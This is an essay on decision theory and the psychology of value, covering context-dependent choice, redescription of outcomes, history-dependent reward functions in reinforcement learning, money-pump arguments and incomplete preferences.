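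The proposal has trouble explaining the choices that matter most here. Brochard and colleagues' gamblers could see the sums they might win or lose, and Bujold and colleagues' monkeys could see the amounts of juice. These are good conditions for planning, yet recent experience still seems to have changed which gambles they accepted. The theory is also incomplete, because a planner can search through the consequences of an action but still needs a value for each one. If those values come from comparisons with recent rewards, the planner will depend on context just as much as they do.

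Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, warned that keeping only the planner could mean losing love and friendship, which might belong to the other two systems. One reader added that natural selection had acted only on what the three systems produce together, so there was no reason to trust any of them alone.

Economists have had a similar argument about advice and policy. Many who study people's mistakes assume that everyone has coherent underlying preferences, which errors of attention, memory or self-control distort, and that policy should serve the preferences people would show without those errors. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this view treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nothing in psychology shows that the inner agent exists. Suppose a man chooses cake when it is at the front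 of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. With perfect reasoning, attention and memory, he would notice that the display affects what he wants. But wanting cake more when it is right in front of him isn't a logical error, and he couldn't work out by reasoning which of the two desires is the real one.

I find this objection convincing for only some of the experimental effects. In a transfer test, there is a fact about how many points each symbol is worth. Someone who learns it can correct her choice, and it makes sense to say that she wanted the points all along. No comparable fact settles how much a dollar lost should weigh against a dollar won, or how many cents make up for 30 seconds of an unpleasant noise. If a person's answer to such a question depends on what she saw beforehand, we can't find her undistorted answer just by removing her mistakes, because we would also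 need evidence that she has one.

### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv go further and doubt that the brain routinely computes values at all. They argue against a common currency, a single internal scale on which the brain could place an orange, a car and an hour of free time. They accept that people can work out such values when they have to. But someone can choose the orange over the car when very thirsty, or the car when they need to get across town, without calculating what either is worth.

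They offer two ways to choose without values. One is to use simple rules, such as comparing flats by rent first and looking at the neighbourhood only if the rents are close. Laboratory studies partly support this, because people who have to uncover information about their options tend to compare them one feature at a time, instead of adding up everything about one option before moving on to the next.

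The other way is to learn what to do without learning what it is worth. In one kind of reinforcement learning, the system keeps a strength for each action, raising it when things turn out better than expected and lowering it when they turn out worse. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, their strengths after enough practice might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The system would always get 3 drops, but nobody could tell from the strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. This would also explain why people in transfer tests sometimes prefer a symbol that loses money to one that wins it. Choosing the milder of two losses was right during learning, and they would have kept the tendency to choose that symbol.

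Hayden and Niv argue that so many neurons seem to track value partly because plenty of other things rise and fall with it, including attention, surprise and the vigour of a movement. They also point to a 1999 study of monkeys in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. They think it is simpler to call this a preference than an adapted value signal. If it is a preference, the neurons reflect a comparison already made.

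That reading doesn't fit the offer value cells, whose firing depends on one juice, whatever the other juice is. The stable exchange rate is easier to reconcile with it. A well-trained monkey might have learned to take juice B whenever there was more than about 2.5 times as much of it, and that rule would still work if the range changed, without any stored value. If Hayden and Niv are right, utility isn't a quantity in the head, and the realist view of it fails. Someone whose rules and habits produced consistent choices would still have a utility function in the constructivist sense, as a summary of her preferences.

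Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the common currency for a different reason. They think people can compare options only with respect to a particular goal or standard, which they call a covering value, after the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a university committee has to choose between two candidates for a lectureship. One has a score of 62 on a common index of research citations and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has 40 and 7. The committee can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But on Walasek and Brown's view, there is no scale of "academic quality" on which it could weigh 22 points of citations against 3 points of teaching. It must decide by one standard, or count how many standards each candidate wins on.

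Trade-offs are still possible *within* a standard. If being one standard deviation more outgoing improves someone's teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and being one standard deviation more conscientious improves it by 0.4, then more of one trait can make up for less of the other. The weights would be different for research. So a person would have something like a separate utility function for each goal, with no common scale for comparing them. When adding a third option reverses someone's preference between two others, Walasek and Brown suspect that the new option has changed which goal the person has in mind.

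Their theory explains why people find it so hard to put a price on pain or safety, but I think they overstate how rarely people can trade one goal for another. If the first candidate were a brilliant researcher who taught only slightly worse than a rival with hardly any research, few committees that cared about both would struggle to choose. That suggests people have at least a rough exchange rate between goals, even if it is too vague to settle close cases. Walasek and Brown also set gambles aside as unrepresentative of everyday life, so their account doesn't cover the monkeys and gamblers whose attitudes to risk changed.

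### Experiments that could settle it

Hayden and Niv describe a direct test for a common currency, which as far as they knew in 2021 nobody had carried out. Experimenters would teach a monkey that one picture means 0.1 ml of juice and another means 0.2 ml, then show it two 0.1 ml pictures together for the first time. If neurons encode amounts of value, they should respond to the pair as they do to the 0.2 ml picture. If they encode which picture is present, there is no reason to expect this. The evidence for value coding would be stronger still if the response stayed the same when the experimenters made the monkey prefer one picture merely by showing it more often.

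Cross and colleagues came close to running this test when they scanned people's brains as they valued items alone and in pairs. The brain seemed to use a shared code for both, as a common currency would imply, but one important region scaled that code differently for single items and pairs.

If later circuits undo the rescaling, but connections adjust more slowly than neurons, a monkey's exchange rate between juices should drift just after the range of one juice changes and then return to its old level. Averaging over a whole block of trials could hide this drift. If researchers looked at the first few trials and found no drift, either the correction is very fast or the choice never depended on the adapted signal.

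To test for covering values, Walasek and Brown suggest telling people which goal matters. If someone choosing between two phones is told to care most about battery life, adding a third phone should no longer affect her choice. This would prove little, because with only one feature to consider, almost any theory predicts that she will pick the phone with the longest battery life. A better test would set a goal that several features serve, such as finding the best phone for a long hiking trip, where battery life, weight and toughness all count. If a third phone still changed her preference between the first two, a switch of goals could not easily explain it.

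A test for stable underlying values should minimize the influence of habit, reflex and ignorance. Researchers could give people several weeks of practice with either small or large stakes, then describe the same new gambles to everyone in full and allow plenty of time to decide. If people's underlying values are stable, each person should choose as she did before the practice. If the two groups still chose differently, with the same wealth and information, it would be much harder to argue that experience had only hidden their utility functions and not changed them.

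## Can a larger utility function take in context and history?

Suppose people in that experiment who have practised with small stakes turn down a gamble that people used to large stakes accept. A defender of the fixed utility function could reply that the two groups face different outcomes, since one risks losing $15 after weeks of small sums and the other after weeks of large ones. A single function can give these outcomes different numbers, just as it did for "soup while hungry" and "soup while full". But the same reply would work for any choices at all, so it needs limits before we can learn anything from it about what a person values.

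### Cake and frog's legs

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) discussed a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered small and medium, but the medium slice when offered small, medium and large. If the slices differ only in size, no single ranking fits both choices, because she chooses small over medium in the first case and medium over small in the second.

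The inconsistency disappears if we describe each slice by its size and by whether it is the largest on the plate. Suppose the guest likes cake but doesn't want to look greedy. The small, medium and large slices score 1, 2 and 3 for size, and taking the largest slice on the plate subtracts 2.5. When there are two slices, the small one scores 1 and the medium one scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the guest takes the small one. When there are three, the small one still scores 1, the medium one scores 2 and the large one scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the guest takes the medium one. One fixed utility function produces both choices.

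R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published an older example in 1957. In the version in Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign that the kitchen cooks well. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, chicken 6 and a ruined steak 0. If he thinks the kitchen has an even chance of cooking steak well, the steak is worth 5 and he orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 90%, the steak is worth 9 and he orders it.

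*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) points out a difference between the two cases. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, and the menu gives him information about it. If a friend told him that the steak was excellent, the frog's legs would stop mattering. The guest wants to avoid taking the largest slice, and nobody can state that aim without mentioning the other slices. Her choice depends on what else is on the plate even though she already knows everything about the slices.

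Only cases like the guest's need a larger utility function. The diner has ordinary utilities and changing beliefs, and the same is probably true of most people in transfer tests.

### Looking outside the choices

Sen used such examples to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something other than the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A stranger who sees the guest take the small slice when there are two and the medium slice when there are three can't tell from those choices alone whether she is polite or confused.

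Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that Sen's examples depend on descriptions that leave out features crucial to the choice. A guest who follows the rule "take the next-to-largest slice" can't apply it unless she knows which slice that is, so the description of each slice should include its rank. Rank is a plain fact about a slice, so including it doesn't add manners to the description. Neumann accepts that this leaves a "less aggressive" notion of consistency.

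Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general method for the repair. They replace each option with a pair, the option and the menu it comes from, and treat two pairs as the same if the menus differ only in ways that don't matter to the person. But they think Sen's point still holds, because we have to know the person's motives before we can say which differences matter, and they seem to be right. Neumann includes each slice's rank because we already know the guest's rule. The guest's two choices would be equally consistent with her caring about how many slices there were, or taking the small slice whenever there was no large one.

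### If every difference counts

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines a more serious problem with redescription that the philosopher John Broome raised. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. If we split "home" into "home" and "home as a coward", the cycle becomes a ranking: home, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

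Redescribing outcomes in the same way can remove any cycle of preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return but who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb has a consistent ranking too. If such redescription were always allowed, nobody could violate transitivity, so it would be meaningless to say that someone satisfied it.

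Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, context belongs in an option's description if it changes how a person perceives the option, and otherwise doesn't affect the option at all. Maurice's case meets Broome's test if staying at home really would be cowardly. Herb's doesn't, because a Fiat share brings the same return whatever he might have bought instead.

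This remedy conflicts with the view of David Hume's followers, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality rules out only inconsistent combinations. To apply Broome's rule, we have to say that some preferences are unreasonable on their own, such as Herb's preference for one Fiat share over an identical one.

Filipović discusses two Humean answers. The first, from the philosopher James Dreier, is to test Maurice with imaginary choices. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he should also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home becomes cowardly once mountaineering is the alternative. But he can say what he would prefer, and if he says mountaineering, the redescription has failed to make his preferences consistent. The second answer is that decision theory assumes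 a description that includes everything the person cares about, and leaves another theory to supply it.

Filipović objects that neither answer excludes Herb, who might care which shares are on offer and still give all the right answers about imaginary choices. Filipović would rather stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some areas of life. His objection matters more for judging whether Herb is rational than for describing what Herb values. If Herb sincerely cares which shares he turned down, a function describing his values should include this. But then returns are not his only aim, and he should be willing to say so when someone points it out.

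### Does a narrow range make a reward different?

In the transfer tests, people liked a 50-point symbol less if they had previously seen it alongside one worth 86. A larger utility function might account for this by treating "50 points, seen in a narrow range" and "50 points, seen in a wide range" as different outcomes.

Under Broome's rule it could not, at least for someone who only wants points, because both symbols pay 50. Filipović notes that Broome rejects a similar redescription, in which a comparison brings new considerations to mind without making the outcome better or worse. A Humean would ask whether people care about the range for its own sake. Most probably don't, since they usually chose the higher payoff once Anlló and colleagues wrote the numbers out.

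The range of available outcomes can still matter for good reasons. Luce and Raiffa imagined an arbitrator who considers how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. Suppose two business partners could each have got up to 10 from a deal, and the arbitrator gives them 6 each, so both fall 4 short. If a new law then caps the first partner's share at 6, the old settlement is still possible, but it now gives her the most she could get and leaves the other partner 4 short. The arbitrator might therefore change it in the other partner's favour. The arbitrator is using the best outcome available to each partner as a standard of fairness, and someone can reasonably care how an outcome compares with that standard.

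Feelings are a harder case. A $20 prize might disappoint someone who has been winning $40, and because disappointment is unpleasant, it seems to be part of the outcome. Filipović gives Maurice a different reason for preferring mountaineering to staying home. He would feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then watched a documentary about them. We can't easily tell whether this feeling satisfies Broome's rule without first deciding whether it is reasonable to mind feeling silly.

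For the gamblers Brochard and colleagues studied, the argument would need evidence that a $15 loss feels worse to someone who has recently seen larger possible gains. The greater weight those people gave to losses isn't such evidence, because Brochard and colleagues inferred it from the same choices the redescription is supposed to explain.

### Counting rankings

Kalai and colleagues propose measuring how far a set of choices is from fitting a single utility function by counting the fewest rankings needed to explain it. Each choice must be the best available option according to at least one of the rankings. Someone with an ordinary utility function needs one ranking, while the diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

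Suppose a person picks one option from every menu of two or more that can be made from four options. There are 11 such menus and 20,736 possible patterns of choice. Only 24 of these patterns fit a single ranking with no ties, so saying that someone has such a ranking rules out almost 99.9% of them.

With more rankings, we can explain more patterns of choice. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain choices among N options, and that the proportion of patterns that need fewer shrinks towards zero as N grows. Almost every possible pattern of choices among 100 options therefore needs 99 rankings. We learn very little about a person from an explanation with that many rankings, because 99 rankings could explain anybody's choices among those options.

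But choices that require many rankings can still have a simple explanation. The choices of someone who always takes the second-largest of N slices require log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is 3 for eight slices and 10 for a thousand. Those of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale would require more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates, although the rule fits in one sentence.

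Kalai and colleagues admit that their method is crude because it uses only the choices. They agree that if we know the guest worries about looking greedy, we should include this in the description, and then one ranking is enough. The same applies to relative coding, since range normalisation is a short formula even though describing the choices of someone who follows it may take many rankings.

### Rewards with a memory

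A utility function can handle path dependence only if its description of an outcome includes the past. Reinforcement learning has a well-developed version of this idea. Its standard reward functions are "Markov", meaning that the reward depends only on the agent's most recent experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives a simple example that doesn't fit this form, in which an agent is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet had it. If the agent's state records only what is happening now, the same delivery sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't.

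A designer can solve this by defining the reward on the whole history of requests and deliveries, or by adding to the state whether anyone is still waiting for coffee. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that a "reward machine" does the same for more complicated tasks. It has a limited set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and for the reward each move brings.

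The person who judges each reward against a reference point, m, can have a fixed function too. In the earlier example, m started at 0 and moved halfway towards each reward. If the state includes m, the value of a reward is always the reward minus m, so her past rewards change m but not the function.

If she adds up the values this larger function gives, a reward of 10 followed by 2 comes to 10 + (2 − 5) = 7, while 2 followed by 10 comes to 2 + (10 − 1) = 11, so she should prefer the smaller reward first. A reward of 10 also raises m by 5 for her next reward, by 2.5 for the one after and by 1.25 for the one after that, and each increase reduces the value of that later reward by the same amount. Over a long life these losses add up to 10, which cancels the original reward. Someone who valued things this way should see little point in good fortune early in life. If she is glad of it anyway,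 the function may predict how pleased she is with each reward and still be wrong about what she values.

A person's choices after one history don't reveal how they compare that history with another. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore begins with a richer set of preferences, which includes comparisons between the same future after a traumatic past and after an elating one. Without such comparisons, the utilities for different histories have no common scale, and the "single" function is really a separate function for each history. Similarly, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a machine's reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the reward function represents.

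### What a reward function can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do and the agent's state is its position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable ways of behaving better than all the others.

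A smaller case shows why. An agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. We want it to press different colours, so red–blue and blue–red are acceptable, while red–red and blue–blue are not. Suppose each press earns a reward that depends only on the room and the colour. The two acceptable sequences together contain one red and one blue press in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore earn the same total, so the acceptable sequences can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the agent's state also records which button it pressed in the first room, the second press can earn a reward only when its colour is different.

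Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function, or showing that none exists, for any finite environment and task of the kinds they study. They show that for some tasks, a suitable reward function exists in each of several environments, but no single function works in all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what preferences must be like for a reward function to represent them. The hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are whole histories. If these satisfy the four utility axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a new step can simply be the amount by which it increases that utility:

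reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history so far)

This makes the hypothesis trivially true, but the agent may need a complete memory of its past to work out the reward.

They prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. When it holds, the utility of an experience t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

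where r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Suppose two possible futures have utilities of 8 and 4, and that an experience with r = 1 and γ = 0.5 comes before them. Their utilities become 5 and 3. An earlier experience can shrink the difference between two futures, or remove it, but can't reverse which one is better.

A monkey whose utility curve adapts fully to the range of rewards, as Monkey C's almost did in the study by Bujold and colleagues, would break this axiom. It might refuse a gamble after weeks of small rewards but accept the same gamble after weeks of larger ones. A Markov reward that depends only on juice can't represent both preferences, but one that also depends on the recent range of rewards might.

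Memory doesn't solve every problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises one quantity on average while keeping the average of another above a fixed limit. Such an agent can violate the independence and continuity axioms, so even its preferences over whole histories may have no utility function. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that ordinary Markov rewards can't express most tasks with several objectives or most tasks that involve particular attitudes to risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to leave out goals that involve incomparable options. If Walasek and Brown are right about how people weigh research against teaching, the hypothesis would exclude many human goals.

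Bowling and colleagues' theorem assumes that a person's goals are rational, but they don't try to show that people satisfy the axioms. They respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goals from the behaviour that results when she pursues them. Experiments would be needed to test whether anyone's goals are rational in this sense.

### The price of a larger function

Suppose a person can receive 3 different outcomes, each in any of 4 contexts. If the past matters as well, the number of values her utility function has to assign grows very quickly:

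| What an outcome's value depends on | Values needed |
|---|---|
| The outcome alone | 3 |
| The outcome and the present context | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| The outcome and the last 2 contexts | 3 × 4² = 48 |
| The outcome and the last 10 contexts | 3 × 4¹⁰ = 3,145,728 |

If she told us one of these values every minute, day and night, the last row would take about six years. With 20 contexts, it would take over six million years. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes the same difficulty for machines. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so a list of what to do after each one soon becomes too large to store.

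A list of separate values, such as the 12 values for four contexts, also doesn't predict what the person would want in a new context. We can predict that with a formula or with a learned reward model that takes context as an input. For example, the model that mixes relative and actual value in a proportion w makes predictions for any context in which we know the rewards, so we can check whether those predictions are wrong.

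Haskell shows how to find the smallest memory that a person's preferences require. Two histories that end in the same physical state can share an entry if the person finds each possible future as good after one history as after the other, and if this remains true whatever happens next. The resulting memory might be a single number, like m, or in the worst case the entire history. Under some further conditions, Haskell can separate it into a part that affects her beliefs and a part that affects her tastes.

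That separation would help with the animals that prefer food they first ate when hungry. If van Swieten and Bogacz are right that such an animal has learned less about the other food, its history can be represented entirely in its beliefs, and its utility function doesn't need to be larger. For the monkeys whose attitudes to gambles changed over weeks, some of the memory probably belongs with tastes. One number may not be enough to represent it, because Bujold and colleagues think that both slow learning and rapid comparison affect value. Two running averages, one fast and one slow, with ten levels each, would have 100 combinations, so a utility function for three outcomes would need 300 values. Researchers could test the function on monkeys that reached the same two averages through different histories. If those monkeys ranked the gambles differently, the function would have to include more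 of their history.

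## Is someone without a single utility function irrational?

Suppose a person's attitude to a gamble depends on which other gambles she has recently seen, though she doesn't care about those other gambles in themselves. A utility function that also took those gambles into account might predict her choices, but it wouldn't describe anything she wants. The best-known argument that she is irrational is that someone could get her to pay for nothing through a series of swaps she agrees to, which philosophers call a money pump.

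### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose a gambler switches between the attitudes of Brochard and colleagues' two groups. After a week of small possible gains, she gives a lost dollar the same weight as a won dollar, but after a week of large ones, she gives it one and a half times the weight. She can buy a ticket for a draw at the end of the year with an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. After a week of small gains, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.50 to her, so she buys it for $1. After a week of large gains, it is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 1.5 × 15 = −1.25. Losing 50 cents counts as −1.5 × 0.50 = −0.75, which is better than keeping the ticket, so she pays 50 cents to get rid of it. She is then back where she started, but $1.50 poorer. After ten rounds, she has lost $15 without ever playing the gamble.

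In the classic version, the conflict lies within one set of preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells a 1955 story in which a dean offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, she is back at her original contract, has lost $60, and is willing to start again.

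Trading at inconsistent rates can cause similar losses. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so if she likes apples at all, she would have done better to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated, because another strategy would have left her with more of something she wants and no less of anything else. To rule out such losses, she has to trade at consistent rates, and a full set of consistent rates amounts to a utility function.

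Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Allais's puzzle. A switch selects either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss decides whether the person gets what the switch selects (tails) or nothing (heads). Before the toss, someone with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch from the million to the gamble, because she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move the switch back, because she can now get the million for certain.

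None of this determines which preference a person should give up. Any of the six possible rankings of her three contracts would protect the academic from the dean.

### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

The academic can protect herself if she knows all the offers in advance. She can see that if she holds the associate contract, she will pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second change would therefore leave her in her original post and $60 poorer. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she stops after the first change. The gambler can also protect herself by not buying a ticket she expects to pay to get rid of.

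But a cleverer dean can exploit her foresight, as *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) showed. He first offers to let her keep the full professorship, with no further offers, for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for nothing, and if she refuses that, the assistant post for nothing. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So her first choice is between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, and she pays the $20, though she could have kept the professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

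The gambler faces a similar trap. Suppose she already has the ticket during a week of small gains, and knows that next week she will pay 50 cents to get rid of it. That would cost her $3 in total by her present weights, so she would pay $1 for a contract that stops her. She then has the ticket and $1 less, which is worse than keeping the ticket without the contract, whichever weights she uses. Still, the formal argument against the academic doesn't apply to her. Gustafsson assumes that preferences stay the same throughout the offers, and sees nothing irrational in revising them. The gambler has a utility function each week, and she loses money because the two functions conflict.

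The academic might instead resolve to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. But when the dean offers the assistant post, she prefers it to what she has, so to keep to her plan she must choose against her preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, including any loyalty to her plans. She could also change her preferences so that the assistant post no longer tempts her. That would stop the pump, but only because she had given up the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational.

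The academic's last defence is to count the context as part of the outcome, so that a contract she has needlessly paid for differs from the same contract kept for free. This again redescribes the outcomes, which is clearly right in some cases but needs the same limits as before. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a customer who paid to fly out and paid again to come home. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted the trip and would still have bought the tickets if she had seen both bills in advance. The academic, however, would not agree in advance to pay $60 for the contract she already has, at least if the contract and the money are all she cares about.

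### When neither option is better

The dean's pump works because the academic prefers each new contract to the one she holds. But people often have no preference either way. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield say such cases are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and think decision theory should help people choose in them.

Suppose a violinist can't rank a law job at $80,000 a year (A) against a place in an orchestra (B). She prefers the same law job at $81,000 (A+) to A, but she still can't rank A+ against B. This means she doesn't find A and B exactly equal, since if she did, the extra $1,000 would make her prefer the law job. No utility function fits these preferences if we treat "no preference" as a tie, because B would need the same number as both A and A+, while A+ needs a higher number than A.

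She can now lose money in two steps. She holds A+ and someone offers to trade her B for it. B is no worse than A+, so she may accept. Then someone offers her A for B. A is no worse than B, so she may accept again, which leaves her with $1,000 a year less than she started with and nothing in return.

A person can avoid the loss by never taking something worse than what they have already turned down. When the violinist swapped A+ for B, she turned down A+. A is worse than A+, so under this rule she keeps B.

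If she looks ahead and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes her act against a preference. In this example, it could do so only if she preferred A to B. But then she would also prefer A+ to B, so she would foresee that giving up A+ could only get her something worse, and she would have kept it.

The rule does make her choice depend on the path she took, although her values don't. Another violinist might have the same preferences and face the same two options, but have started in the orchestra and never had the chance of A+. The rule allows the second violinist to take the law job, A, but forbids the first to take it.

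*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal version of this rule for people who plan ahead. The person takes the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that she earlier considered worse than another of them. She may follow any plan that remains. The paper proves that someone who chooses this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and it extends the result to decisions that involve chance.

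According to *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), the principle that descriptions should not affect preferences assumes complete preferences, and without them some framing effects can be rational. If the violinist has no ranking of law and music, a conversation about rent may lead her to choose law and a concert may lead her to choose music, without either choice being an error. The students whose prices followed an arbitrary number in Ariely and colleagues' experiment may have been in a similar position.

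### Do money pumps prove completeness?

Yudkowsky argues that many mathematical results support the same conclusion, that anyone who avoids dominated strategies will look as if they maximise expected utility. He thinks expected utility is the natural framework for checking one's own decisions, or for predicting a very capable AI, because no rival theory has as many results in its favour.

But the best-known of these results assume completeness. It is an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which doesn't involve losses. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites as the real argument for expected utility, does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but only for someone whose preferences are already complete and transitive. It is easy to prove that a person has no cycles in her preferences if she can name a price for every swap and nobody can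 pump her for money. But if she can name a price for every swap, her preferences are already complete. Yudkowsky himself describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

Gustafsson accepts that completeness needs its own argument, and gives one based on the violinist's loss. By the time she swaps B for A, the job at $81,000 is no longer available, so it is a sunk cost and can't make this second swap irrational. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, so the first must have been the mistake. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so the first swap was a mistake even if she then stays in the orchestra. Gustafsson concludes that she should follow a rule of never giving something up for a later choice that could leave her with a worse version of it and can't leave her with anything better.

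An employer can use this caution against her. Suppose she has the law job at $81,000 and knows that the employer will make these offers in turn, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She keeps the law job with a $1,000 pay cut.
2. She keeps the law job with a $2,000 pay cut.
3. She joins the orchestra.
4. She joins the orchestra at $1,000 a year less than in the third offer.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law job on full pay. At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might take the worse-paid orchestra job. To be cautious, she should accept the third offer if she gets that far. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between law with a $2,000 cut and the orchestra. She has no preference there either, so she might take the cut. To avoid that risk, she should accept the first offer, which loses her $1,000 a year she could have kept.

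One reply is that she can refuse all four offers. Unlike the academic, she never has to turn down anything she prefers to what she will end up with. Gustafsson considers someone who keeps to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it, and argues that it would not be irrational for her to abandon it at the fourth offer. She had ruled out the worse-paid orchestra job because a better-paid one was available, and by the fourth offer the better-paid job is no longer available.

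That answer doesn't seem strong enough. The violinist can safely refuse the pay cut if she knows she will keep to her plan, even if abandoning it wouldn't be irrational. Gustafsson replies that the argument for caution doesn't depend on what she expects to do, but this is hard to accept as advice. If she knows she will keep to her plan, she has no reason to pay $1,000 a year to guard against abandoning it. Remembering what she has turned down doesn't make her worse off either, since she uses the memory only to decide between options she can't rank.

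Another argument for completeness comes from John Wentworth, who once rejected it. In *Why Subagents?*, he argued that a committee whose members can each veto a swap may have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. He withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents*, written with David Lorell. Suppose John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

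They can do better with a contract. Suppose that, over 100 pizzas, 20 would change from mushroom to anchovy if John gave up his veto, and 40 would change from anchovy to pepperoni if David gave up his. John agrees to give up his veto permanently, and David agrees to give up his with a probability of one half. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Both men gain, and together they act on more complete preferences. The same could be true of a violinist divided between income and music.

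This is a good argument against refusing every swap that isn't a clear improvement. Someone who could swap A for B and then B for A+ should accept B to get A+. But a violinist who plans ahead will do that without first deciding how B compares with A. The contract also works only if both parties have similar expectations about which swaps will come up, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. In their model, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

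Another objection, from a reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that once such a person has chosen a plan, she acts as if her preferences were complete. The essay responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have gone to the water. The objection matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems willing to shut down, because that proposal depends on how the system later behaves. It matters less for what a person values, because if the violinist could as easily have planned on music, her years as a lawyer don't show that she ranked law higher.

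### Preferring what every function prefers

Incomplete preferences can still have a precise mathematical description. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a representation theorem that drops completeness and keeps the other axioms, with a suitably strong form of continuity. It represents a person's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The person finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when *every* function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B.

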